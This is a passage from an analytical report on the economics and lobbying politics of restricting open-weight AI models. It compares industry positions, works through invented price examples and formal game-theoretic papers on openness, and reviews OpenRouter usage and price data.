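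The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own. They also said open weights create competition among cloud companies and chip makers as well as model developers, and free customers from depending on one supplier. They accepted that developers lose control of weights after release, but said that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They asked the government to expand access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They also defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted targeted legal remedies for any unlawful copying.

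OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first. Both added their names over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, which left Anthropic as the only leading developer that had not signed. The signatures are weak evidence of what the two companies want, because they came after two days of public criticism and because a company can sign a letter against premature restrictions and still support restrictions it considers timely. OpenAI had been warning officials about distillation in the same weeks. Still, both companies have now publicly opposed the kind of rule Sacks accused OpenAI of wanting, and reversing later would embarrass them.

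### Amodei's three requests

Amodei explained Anthropic's absence in a statement published on 27 July. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He said that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would not stop criminals or hostile governments, though it would protect American AI companies from competition, which "has never been my goal".

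He then asked for three other measures. Masnick, writing on Techdirt (2026), thought these conditions would have much the same effect as a ban, though he did not object equally to all three.

| Amodei's request | His reason | Masnick's view | Could a developer still publish weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and stop smuggling | China cannot train stronger models than the US without American chips | A flawed policy, but not aimed at a business model | Yes, though Chinese developers would have less computing power |
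| Crack down on industrial-scale distillation | It lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would allow | Blocks cheaper rivals and adds nothing to safety | Yes, if the developer had not trained on a rival's outputs in a way the law forbade |
| Require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models before release | Tests would find cyber, biological and alignment risks | Reasonable in itself, but could become paperwork only large companies can afford | Only if an open model could pass |

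Masnick's case rests mainly on Amodei's proposed crackdown on distillation. Masnick reasoned that if tests catch dangerous models however their developers trained them, the crackdown has no safety purpose, so it must be meant to hobble competitors. But Amodei proposed it because he fears that the Chinese government will obtain more powerful models than the American government, perhaps by training them in secret, and a test before public release would not catch a secret model. Masnick has therefore not shown that the request is a pretext.

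The request would still serve Anthropic's business. The company says that three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it complained to the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack. Stout thinks companies in Anthropic's position should solve the problem themselves, because the owner of an API sees account creation, payments and query patterns long before a regulator could. He argues that if the government restricted open models instead, it would shield developers from the results of their own poor security. Amodei replied, in a footnote to the statement that PPC Land reported, that Anthropic can often identify such accounts only after much of the copying is done, and that the fake accounts keep changing.

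How much a crackdown would hurt open models depends on how much they rely on distillation, which is disputed. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model at industrial scale to build K3. Ball doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, and Masnick reported that several people he had spoken to thought Fable 5 was too new for Moonshot to have had enough time. If the doubters are right, a crackdown would have done Moonshot little harm and would be hard to compare with a ban, so Masnick's warning is strongest if Kratsios's accusation is true. Advocates of open models also told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on developers who did not distil anything.

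The testing request comes closest to an API-only mandate. If testers count what a model can do once someone has removed its safeguards, the same model could pass when hosted but fail when released openly, as under SB 1047's bar on unreasonable risk. Amodei did not say how testers should treat this case. He wrote that tests should settle whether open models are riskier, and he mentioned research, including Anthropic's own, into making them safer. He also endorsed exempting less capable models from start-ups and universities. That addresses part of Masnick's worry about paperwork but does not help a young company that trains a highly capable model.

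Together, the three measures would be much less restrictive than a ban for an American company that trains its own model and passes the tests, but they could be nearly as restrictive as a ban for a Chinese developer that depends on American chips and the outputs of American models. Since the strongest open models come from China, American customers could lose access to much of what they now download, even though Amodei opposes removing that access directly.

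Anthropic has also sought stricter rules for itself. According to Axios, it has backed state AI laws and proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, to screen advanced models before release. It supported a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Anthropic would be unlikely to ask for tests of its own models if it wanted only to burden its rivals. But it employs many safety researchers and could probably meet such duties more easily than most companies, so it may also expect to gain from strict rules. Newcomer reported that, ahead of the midterm elections, Anthropic was doubling its spending with a political committee that favours AI regulation.

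### Who gains from open weights

The letter's supporters also had a lot at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so the more organisations run their own, the less it depends on a few very large customers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter by writing that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models", and both kinds run on Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia also publishes its own open models, the Nemotron series. In late July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with 37 members, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic did not join.

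Cloud companies can host an open model without its developer's permission. Under a mandate, they would have to negotiate with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for the right to sell the best models. Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic, would lose some cloud business, but their stakes would become more valuable.

Customers had the simplest interest, which was price. Newcomer reported that more than 200 start-ups and investors, including leaders from Y Combinator, Replit and Yelp, formed the Little Tech Alliance and wrote to the administration to oppose a ban on Chinese models. SpaceX, which signed the letter, has since bought Anysphere, whose coding model was built on a version of Kimi, a Chinese model. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that build on open models, and in an essay on open-source leadership it presents the issue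 as a contest with China to supply the world's AI infrastructure. It has also invested in OpenAI, so its position can't be inferred from its investments alone.

Sacks also has interests. Dellinger noted that Sacks reportedly holds nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI, that he helped kill federal AI legislation, and that he had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture long before K3 appeared. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that on 17 July, before he attacked Ball, he was already using K3's success to argue for a hands-off approach to AI regulation. His holdings don't make his accusation false, and Ball's prediction is likewise not a proposal just because of OpenAI's revenue.

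Meta's record shows how much a commitment to openness can depend on business interests. In July 2024, while the company was fighting SB 1047, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open-source AI. He wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little, and that it did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. In April 2026 the company launched its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a hosted model.

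In 2024 Meta warned that regulation would stop it from publishing its strongest models, but it later stopped without any such regulation. It signed the open-weights letter three months after stopping, and has since published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. Meta now wants to keep the right to publish while holding back its best models, at least for now. A mandate covering only the most capable models would therefore restrict it much less than it would have in 2024. This makes it a little more credible that Meta supports the letter on principle, but its support is a little less useful for predicting what it would release.

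Truthout argued that neither camp challenges corporate power. It compared the open-weights letter with "Pacing the Frontier", a petition of 28 July in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development. Truthout argued that the letter would spread AI through the economy, while the petition would make the companies that build the strongest systems indispensable to writing the rules for them. Either way, it said, private companies would keep the chips, the data centres and most of the profits. Nvidia dominates advanced AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing. All four signed the open-weights letter, which also asks for public money for computing.

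This is a fair correction to the letter's language about sharing the gains of AI. Someone who downloads a model can use it but doesn't own any of the company or have a say in its decisions. But Truthout's argument is about who should own AI, while the dispute over API-only mandates is about how many companies can compete to supply it. Open weights can make the market for models more competitive even if the market for chips stays just as concentrated.

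### Pressure from outside the AI companies

In November 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by Hindustan Times, that the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. The plan would discourage using Chinese models without banning them, much as Ball had predicted, though through a different method. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

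The label would apply to companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. Airbnb responded that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it runs its few Chinese models, all open-source, only through approved American providers. This suggests that the plan could work, since a well-known company was playing down its use of Chinese models before any rule existed. The label would also be the same for a Chinese model on an American server and one on a server in China, although only the second sends customers' data abroad.

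The people Reuters described as pressing for action were security hawks who feared that Beijing was using cheap models to make American companies dependent. John Moolenaar, chair of the House select committee on China, welcomed the idea and said that risks remain even when companies run the models on their own machines. Reuters named no AI company as having asked for it. OpenAI and Anthropic would still benefit, because many customers would buy their hosted models instead.

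The Business Software Alliance argued in its December appeal for open-weight models that their benefits, including lower AI costs, reach every sector of industry, Dille reported. The alliance represents companies that buy models to put in their products, so it shares the start-ups' interest in cheap models. Opposition to restrictions therefore extends well beyond Nvidia and the developers of open models.

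### What lobbying records can and cannot show

American lobbying law requires companies to report every quarter how much they spent, which issues and bills they raised, and which parts of government they approached, but not which side they took. A filing can therefore show that OpenAI lobbied on open-weight models but not what it wanted. Public evidence of what companies requested comes instead from submissions, letters and testimony, which they write knowing that others will read them. Private requests surface mainly through leaks, and a single leak, such as the claim that labs propose a ban every few months, settles little.

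The records do establish the companies' interests, but those interests only roughly predict their positions. They explain why Nvidia supports open weights and why Meta's policy changed when its business did. They don't explain well why Google opposed SB 1047 while Musk supported it, or why Microsoft promotes open models while owning part of OpenAI.

Motive is even harder to establish. Amodei has held his views about dangerous AI for years, and the policies that follow from them would help his company. Someone could ask for the same crackdown on distillation because they believed every word of his statement or only because they wanted to weaken Moonshot. Internal documents might reveal the motive, as they have in lawsuits against other industries, but nobody has published any from this dispute.

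A company's request for a rule also doesn't show what the rule would do, or that it will be adopted. Officials dropped the restrictions they considered in 2025. The administration's later framework for testing models states that it does not restrict open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The disclosure plan, which no AI company is reported to have requested, could help OpenAI and Anthropic more than anything they have publicly asked for.

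## What economic models predict

A leading developer's gain from an API-only mandate would depend mainly on what its customers could use instead.

### Five cases with invented prices

Suppose one company leads the market with a hosted model that is worth $6 per million tokens to every customer and costs the company $1 per million to run. A rival developer has published the weights of a model worth $4, and an older open-weight model worth $2 is also online. Both open-weight models cost $0.50 per million to run. Customers choose the model whose value exceeds its price by the most, and in a tie they choose the leader's.

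Without any rule, competition among hosts pushes the price of the $4 model down to $0.50, so customers who choose it gain $3.50. The leader has to match that gain, so it can charge at most $2.50 ($6 minus $3.50). The older model offers a gain of only $1.50, so it doesn't affect the leader's price.

A mandate raises that price only if customers lose the $4 model or have to pay more for it. The older model stays available in every case because its weights are already online.

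| Case | Customers' best alternative | Gain it offers | Leader's highest price | Leader's margin over its running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | The rival's model at $0.50 | $3.50 | $2.50 | $1.50 |
| Mandate, and the rival's developer stays on as a host that cuts its price to cost | The rival's model at $0.50 | $3.50 | $2.50 | $1.50 |
| Mandate, and the rival's developer leaves the market | The older open model at $0.50 | $1.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
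| Domestic mandate drives out the rival, but an equally good foreign model stays downloadable | The foreign model at $0.50 | $3.50 | $2.50 | $1.50 |
| Same domestic mandate, plus a ban on using the foreign model | The older open model at $0.50 | $1.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |

Where the price rises, the leader takes an extra $2 per million tokens from its customers, but nothing is wasted because everyone keeps using the same model. Waste appears once customers differ. Suppose a few of them do simple work, for which the leader's model is worth $3, the rival's $2.80 and the older one $2. Without a rule, they use the rival's model and gain $2.30. If the rival leaves, the leader's price of $4.50 is too high for them, so they use the older model and gain $1.50. They lose $0.80 per million tokens, which no one else receives.

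If the rival stays on as a host, the protection it gives customers may not last. Every customer in the example buys from the leader, so the rival's developer earns nothing from the low price that protects them. If it raised its price to $1.50 to recover some of its training costs, the leader could charge $3.50. If it ran out of money, the leader could charge $4.50. Publishing the weights avoids this problem because other hosts can keep selling a model after its developer has failed, but training the next model still requires money.

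The United States is closest to the case with a downloadable foreign model, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In the example, an American mandate would have little effect on prices if it left those models alone, but banning their use would raise prices a lot. Official warnings of the kind Ball described could also raise prices, though by less. If the warnings reduced the foreign model's value to customers from $4 to $3, the leader could charge $3.50 even though the model remained legal to use.

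All of this assumes a single leader. If two companies had hosted models worth $6 that cost $1 to run, each would undercut the other until the price was close to $1, whatever the rule on open weights. Even a weaker second company, with a model worth $5.50 and the same running cost, could offer customers a gain of $4.50. The leader could then charge no more than $1.50, which is less than it could charge when competing with the open-weight rival.

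In practice, the leaders may compete less intensely than that. One company's model may be better for coding and another's for writing, so each has customers the other can't easily win. A company may also lack the computing power to serve everyone who wants to switch. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 three days after unveiling it because demand had overwhelmed its capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Open weights ease such shortages because other companies can run the model on their own servers. How much a mandate affects prices therefore depends as much on how hard OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other as on the quality of open models.

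### Raising rivals' costs

A rule can help the leading company without driving its competitors out of the market. Economists use the phrase "raising rivals' costs" for a strategy in which a company benefits from something that makes competing more expensive, even if it pays part of the added cost itself.

Suppose a set of safety duties adds $1 per million tokens to the rival's cost in the example but only $0.20 to the leader's, because the leader can spread its compliance staff over far more customers. The rival's lowest price rises from $0.50 to $1.50, which lets the leader raise its price from $2.50 to $3.50. After paying for the duties, the leader's margin is $0.80 higher, up from $1.50 to $2.30. If the duties had added $1 to both companies' costs, the leader's margin would have stayed at $1.50 and customers would have paid the full increase.

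A company's support for a rule that costs it money, such as Anthropic's support for compulsory testing, is therefore weak evidence that the company expects the rule to leave it worse off.

An API-only mandate would raise costs for developers that now give away their weights and leave the hosting to others, because they would have to rent servers, bill customers and screen users. Alibaba and Moonshot already sell access to their own models, so their extra costs might be small. The costs would be much larger for a university group or a non-profit, and some of these groups would probably stop offering models.

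### How openness affects fine-tuning

The price example assumes each model's quality is fixed, but fine-tuning can improve a model, and how much depends on the fine-tuner's access to it. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and a company that fine-tunes it for a particular field.

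The developer chooses a level of openness, ω, between 0 and 1. At 0 it doesn't release the model, just above 0 it offers tightly limited access, and at 1 it publishes every component with no restrictions on use. The model starts with performance α₀, which the fine-tuner can raise to α₁. Performance stands for revenue, so doubling performance doubles revenue. A contract gives the developer a share δ of this revenue, but openness reduces that share to δ(1 − ω), because a developer can't charge much for something people can download. The fine-tuner keeps the remaining 1 − δ(1 − ω).

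The fine-tuner's cost has two parts:

(α₁ − α₀)²/ω + cα₁ω

The first part is the cost of improving the model. It grows with the square of the improvement because each further step is harder than the last, and it is divided by ω, so every step costs more when the model is less open. The second part is the cost of running the model, where c is the running cost per unit of performance. This part rises with openness because the fine-tuner takes over hosting from the developer.

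To find the best amount of fine-tuning, compare what one more unit of performance brings in with what it costs. It brings in 1 − δ(1 − ω), less cω for running the model. It costs 2(α₁ − α₀)/ω in extra development. The fine-tuner stops where the two are equal, which gives

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2

With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, for example, the improvement at full openness (ω = 1) is 1 × (1 − 0 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2. At ω = 0.2 it is 0.2 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.12)/2 = 0.048, about a quarter as much.

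The size of the gap depends on running costs. With c = 0.1, one of the values Qiu and colleagues use, the improvement is 0.45 at full openness and 0.058 at an openness of ω = 0.2. With c = 0.9, the improvement is greatest at an openness of about 0.63, because a fine-tuner with expensive servers does better if the developer does part of the hosting. A start-up without its own hardware might also prefer this arrangement.

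Qiu and colleagues model a rule that penalises a developer whose openness falls below a threshold, much as the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties. They don't model a ban on publishing weights, so applying their game to an API-only mandate, which would cap ω, is an inference. If hosted access corresponded to an ω of 0.2, the fine-tuner in the first illustration would do about three-quarters less. Nobody has measured where a real API falls on this scale, and an API with a good fine-tuning service could be well above 0.2.

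### Who a release ban would bind

The developer in the game receives a share of the revenue and a gain in reputation that grows with the model's openness. It also pays for documentation and risk management before publishing, and this cost rises with the model's performance. Qiu and colleagues find that developers generally prefer to keep their models closed as their starting model gets better, since a strong model earns plenty of revenue without anyone improving it.

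A calculation with the paper's formulas shows how sharply a developer's incentive to open its model can change with the model's strength. Suppose the developer's contractual share is 0.5, the running cost is 0.1, and the reputational gain from full openness is a tenth of the model's performance. A developer with a very weak model (α₀ = 0.01) gets 0.036 from full openness and 0.004 from keeping the model almost entirely closed. A developer with a strong model (α₀ = 1) gets 0.4 from closure and would lose 0.855 by opening it fully. This calculation holds the contract fixed, but in the paper the two companies bargain over it.

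A further inference is that a ban on releasing model weights would restrict weaker developers more than leaders. A leader that prefers hosting would lose nothing, while a weaker developer that publishes its model to get it adopted would lose its preferred option.

The paper's comparison of real models, which stops at the end of 2024, shows closed models several months ahead of open ones, as the game predicts. Kimi K3 fits less well, because Moonshot published it even though it came close to the best hosted models. The mismatch arises partly because the game has no rival developers, so a model counts as strong by an absolute standard. Taken literally, the game implies that every developer closes its models as the technology improves. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Chinese developers first published their models because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from customers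 around San Francisco. A company in that position may open a model that is excellent by last year's standards because customers have better-known options.

The game also leaves out rival developers, which limits what it can show about entrenchment. A ban can't benefit the developer it binds, because it only removes a choice. Any benefit to the leading companies would come through competition, and Qiu and colleagues leave competition between a closed incumbent and several other developers for future work.

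Their results on rules that encourage openness bear on where a mandate should stop. In one example with a weak starting model (α₀ = 0.1), a penalty of 0.05 for falling short of an openness level of 0.6 raises final performance from 0.10 to 0.27. The developer's payoff rises from 0.048 to 0.058 and the fine-tuner's from 0.048 to 0.109. With a strong model, pushing for openness mostly moves money from the developer to the fine-tuner, and a threshold set too high leads the developer either to pay the penalty and stay closed or to withdraw the model. A mandate that covered weak models would therefore give up gains that both sides could share. A mandate that covered only very strong models would give up less, because fewer developers would have published those models anyway.

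### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) describes a different game, which includes a competitor. The players are an incumbent developer, a company that builds an application on the incumbent's model, and an entrant that offers another model in a second period. The application company is the customer of both developers.

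In the first period, the incumbent chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, η. Openness makes the incumbent's model easier to adapt, so the customer puts more effort into the application and uses the model more. But openness also helps the entrant, because published tools and technical information let the customer reuse parts of its work with a different model later.

Experience pulls the other way. A customer that has worked with one model learns how it fails and how best to adapt it, and the game assumes that this knowledge is useless with the entrant's model. If k measures how much experience lowers the cost of continuing, and Q₁ is the customer's effort in the first period, the customer stays with the incumbent at equal fees when

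kQ₁ ≥ η₁

The saving from experience must be at least as large as the saving the incumbent's published material would give the customer on the entrant's model. The incumbent's best strategy depends on k. The figures below apply the paper's formulas to one set of its illustrative values: a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5.

| Strategy | k | Fee, period 1 | Openness, period 1 | Customer's choice, period 2 | Customer's effort, periods 1 and 2 |
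|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Entrant | 3.1 and 14.1 |
| Defend | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | Incumbent | 1.7 and 7.5 |
| Dominate | 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | Incumbent | 5.4 and 13.6 |

When experience matters little, keeping the customer would cost the incumbent too much, so it "harvests". It opens the model fully to encourage use, charges the high fee and lets the customer go. When experience matters more, the incumbent "defends" its position by keeping the high fee and publishing much less, which makes the entrant's model more expensive to adopt. When experience matters a great deal, the incumbent "dominates" by cutting its fee. The customer then uses the model so heavily that its experience ties it to the incumbent even though the incumbent publishes nearly everything. (The label refers to this one customer and doesn't mean that the incumbent dominates the market.)

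Dominate is the strategy under which forcing openness can backfire. Suppose k is 0.26 and a law requires full openness. The entrant's model becomes so easy to adapt that the incumbent can't keep the customer even at the low fee. The incumbent no longer has a reason to build up the customer's experience, so it raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The customer's effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rises only from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second. Total welfare, meaning the three companies' profits plus the benefit to users, falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

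At these values, forced openness lowers welfare only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the analysis covers. It raises welfare for every k from 0.192 to 0.257 and changes nothing below that. This trap also depends on experience with one model being almost useless with another. When Xu and colleagues let some experience carry over, the trap disappears once the strength of the transferable part exceeds about 0.005, which is tiny compared with a k of 0.26. A company's test questions and knowledge of its own customers are probably useful with any model. The result is a good warning that developers may change prices in response to an openness rule, but it gives little support to the idea that closed models are better for customers.

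Xu and colleagues don't model a release ban either, but their cost formulas allow a rough version. Suppose a leader offers only hosted access, with an openness of 0.2 in both periods, and k is 0.2. It charges the high fee at first and matches the entrant's low fee later. The customer's experience is then worth a factor of 1.3, so staying with the leader scores 1.3 × 1.2, or 1.56. A higher score means cheaper adaptation and more profit. An entrant that publishes its weights and tools, at the maximum openness of 1.5, scores 1.2 × 2.5, or 3, so the customer switches. If a mandate held the entrant to 0.2 as well, it would score only 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44, and the customer would stay with the leader. The customer's effort in the second period would then be about half of what it would have been with the open model.

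In this version, the leader keeps the customer without raising its price, because the entrant still charges the low fee. A mandate could therefore entrench a leader without this showing up in price data. But the calculation probably overstates the effect. The paper's measure of openness combines access to weights with documentation, tools, stable interfaces and licence terms, and a mandate would remove only the access to weights. An entrant with a well-documented API could still be fairly easy to adopt. The game also leaves out customers who run a model on their own machines and independent companies that host it, so it can't capture the price competition between hosts in the invented example.

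One extension of the game comes close to raising rivals' costs. The entrant pays a fixed cost to enter, and the incumbent announces its second-period fee before the entrant decides. At the illustrative values above, an entry cost below about 2.8 does not change the fees or the customer's choices. Between 2.8 and 7.0, the incumbent can limit what it publishes just enough to make entry unprofitable, then charge the high fee in the second period. Xu and colleagues call this strategy Exclude. At 7.0 or more, the entrant never enters, so the incumbent opens its model fully and still charges the high fee.

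If an API-only mandate raised the cost of entry by requiring newcomers to build a hosting service before they could reach users, it could move the market from the low fee to the high one. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't connect entry costs to any law. The result for very high entry costs also shows that an open model isn't proof of a competitive market, because a company that fears no rival can also choose to be open.

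### Would open weights discourage investment?

The strongest economic case for restricting open weights is about future models. Ball claimed in his post on Kimi K3 that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress by discouraging investment in the most advanced models. Neither game can test this claim, because Qiu and colleagues take the starting model's performance as given, and Xu and colleagues assume that the competing models are about equally capable.

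Lambert agreed with Ball's mechanism and explained it. Strong open models cut the profit margins of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving them less to spend on the next model. Investors also come to expect smaller long-run profits, so raising money gets harder. He didn't think this would stop the two companies from being among the most valuable in the world. He also thought somewhat slower progress at the frontier was good for society, because it would come with wider use of AI and less concentration of power in a few companies, and would give people more time to solve hard problems.

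The invented example shows when Ball's argument holds. Suppose the leader expects to sell 1,000 trillion tokens over its model's life. With an open-weight rival in the market, its margin is $1.50 per million tokens, so it earns $1.5 billion before the cost of training. If a mandate drives the rival out, the margin rises to $3.50 and the leader earns $3.5 billion. A model that costs $1 billion to train is worth building either way, so the mandate only moves $2 billion from customers to the leader. Ball's argument holds for a model that costs $3 billion, which is worth building only with the mandate. A model that costs $5 billion isn't worth building even with the mandate.

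In this example, the extra money for training comes entirely from the higher price. If two equal leaders competed the price down to running cost, neither could recover its training costs, even with a mandate. The argument that a mandate supports investment therefore depends on the mandate weakening competition. Weaker competition may be worth it if the models the extra money funds are valuable enough, but it is hard to make this argument and also claim that the mandate wouldn't entrench anyone.

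In the example, if the leader raises its model's value from $6 to $7, it can charge $1 more whether or not the open-weight rival exists. The mandate therefore makes the leader richer without increasing its reward for the next improvement, at least until rivals catch up. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) contains a similar result for spending on safety, where open-weight models change buyers' alternatives but not the level of investment. Spending on capability could behave differently, especially if followers match each improvement within months, because the reward is then brief and a leader may reasonably decide to spend less on the next step.

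Stout replied to Ball that cheap substitutes need not deter investment. Linux, the free operating system, copies many functions of Windows and macOS, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud industry on it, and profits moved to data, distribution and applications. Stout also argued that Ball's position undermines itself, because free models are little threat if customers keep paying for the most advanced ones, and customers who switch have decided that the better model isn't worth the extra price.

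The Linux comparison applies better to Google than to Anthropic. A company with a search engine, an advertising business and a cloud service can profit from cheap models, while a company that mainly sells access to models needs something else to sell first. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places the competitive pressure mainly on models and warns that companies dependent on them may lose margin before they have built other defences. If so, open weights might shift investment in advanced models towards large companies with other income more than reduce it. A mandate would slow this different sort of concentration by protecting companies that mainly sell model access.

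Stout's argument about customers holds as long as the cheaper model doesn't depend on the expensive one. When a follower trains its model on a leader's outputs, customers can sensibly prefer the copy and still be worse off if nobody pays to develop the next original. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) analyses this problem, in which smaller companies reach fairly high quality at much lower cost. One remedy it considers is for the leader to distil its own model and sell the cheaper version, which preserves competition and protects users to some extent. An API-only mandate would be a poor remedy because the follower could still sell its low-cost copy through its own API, even though it could no longer offer the model as a free download.

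Ball went further and warned that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism", as Scientific American reported. He reasoned that if no private company can earn back the cost of training, the state will have to supply AI as public infrastructure. Stout answered that open-source software is a public good that private companies and volunteers have supplied for decades. That is true, but thousands of contributors can each write a small part of Linux, while a training run needs someone to pay for a very large amount of computing at once. Nvidia and Meta have had commercial reasons to fund open models without charging for them. It is uncertain whether enough companies will have such reasons as costs rise, and Meta's decision to keep its newest flagship model private suggests that those reasons may not last.

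Stout also doubted that Chinese developers are giving models away to destroy their competitors and raise prices afterwards. A company that sells below cost to ruin its rivals has to recover its losses later. That is hard to do with weights that anyone can already download, because the published model would keep holding down prices. The developer could still try to recover its losses on the next model by offering it only through an API. Lambert noted that Alibaba long sold its largest models this way.

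## What prices, usage and revenue show

If an API-only mandate raises prices by taking away customers' next-best choice, the effect depends on how good that choice is today and how many customers have taken it. Much of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, an American service that lets software developers reach hundreds of models, hosted and open, through one account. OpenRouter records which model each customer picked and what it cost, data that the leading developers keep private.

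### Two counts from one service

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, collected daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Hosted models, which they call closed, accounted for about 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on those of DeepSeek, the open developer with the highest sales. Yet, weighted by usage, open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and cost about 16% as much.

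A year later, OpenRouter's data looked very different. In August 2026, 60% of its token requests from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren's account of a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the report on 20 November 2026.

Both figures come from OpenRouter, so the gap between them must come mainly from their dates and whose requests they count. Nagle and Yue counted customers everywhere, while the committees' figure covers only Americans. Chinese developers also released much stronger models between the two dates. ITPro's *Open weight models are closing the capability gap with frontier models* reports the consultancy Juniper's finding that Chinese models overtook American ones on OpenRouter in February 2026, when they processed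 4.12 trillion tokens against 2.94 trillion.

The 60% figure also doesn't measure spending. If open models handle 60% of tokens at 16% of the closed price, they account for only about 19% of spending, and if they cost a thirtieth as much, about 5%. Closed models could therefore still hold 80% to 95% of the revenue on OpenRouter with only 40% of the tokens. MindStudio's *Open Weights vs Closed Weights* describes this pattern on the web host Vercel, where open models overtook closed ones in tokens between June and August while the closed developers kept most of the revenue. This only partly confirms the pattern, because MindStudio sells AI software and Vercel's customers, like OpenRouter's, are mostly developers.

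Neither count covers much of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter accounts for around 1% of worldwide spending on running models, or as little as 0.3% by one of their methods. They leave out chatbot subscriptions and fine-tuned models. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models, because its purpose is to let them switch between models. But a company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines leaves no billing record. The House report warns, in Uren's account, that relying on spending data from routing services could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese open-weight models.

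These errors bias the token figures in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The effect on revenue is clearer. The missing contracts are mostly with the leading developers, and the missing private copies earn their developers nothing, so the closed models' share of revenue across the whole market is probably at least as high as it is on OpenRouter.

### Where the price gap comes from

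Nagle and Yue attribute the low price of open models mainly to competition between hosts. When they wrote, sixteen companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

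Other estimates compare Chinese models with American or foreign ones. This differs from comparing open models with hosted ones, because some Chinese models are hosted and some American ones are open. TechNode's *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (2026) reports figures from the bank UBS, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists developers' own prices.

| Source and date | Comparison | How many times dearer | Main weakness |
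|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, May to September 2025 | Closed and open models on OpenRouter, weighted by usage | About 6 | Published prices only, so private discounts don't appear |
| UBS, in TechNode, July 2026 | Foreign and leading Chinese models | 5 to 10 | A bank's estimate, which doesn't separate open from hosted models |
| Juniper, in ITPro, 2026 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and Chinese ones | 2.5 to 10 | As above |
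| House committees, in Uren, November 2026 | American and Chinese models | Up to 30 | The widest gap, not the average, and no estimate of what it costs to run a model privately |
| TecAdmin, November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | 5 for input, 9 for output | Only two models, which differ in quality |

These are all prices per token, and a weaker model may need more tokens or several attempts to finish a job. Inc. Russia reported that Chenyu Zhao, a co-founder of Fireworks AI, made this point at a conference in Helsinki in November, even though his company's business is hosting and fine-tuning open models.

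The comparison between Fable 5.2 and Qwen4-Max is the most useful for judging a mandate, because an API-only mandate would leave Qwen4-Max, a hosted model, on sale. Its low price must have some cause other than competition between hosts. UBS estimates that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones, and that their developers still earn gross margins of 20% to 40% on API sales. The House committees say that state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Both accounts can be true, because gross margins exclude the cost of training.

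A mandate would therefore leave some cheap models available, but customers who won't send their data to China would lose one. They can use a Chinese open-weight model on an American server, but they can use Qwen4-Max there only if Alibaba licenses an American host.

### Why Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere chose open models

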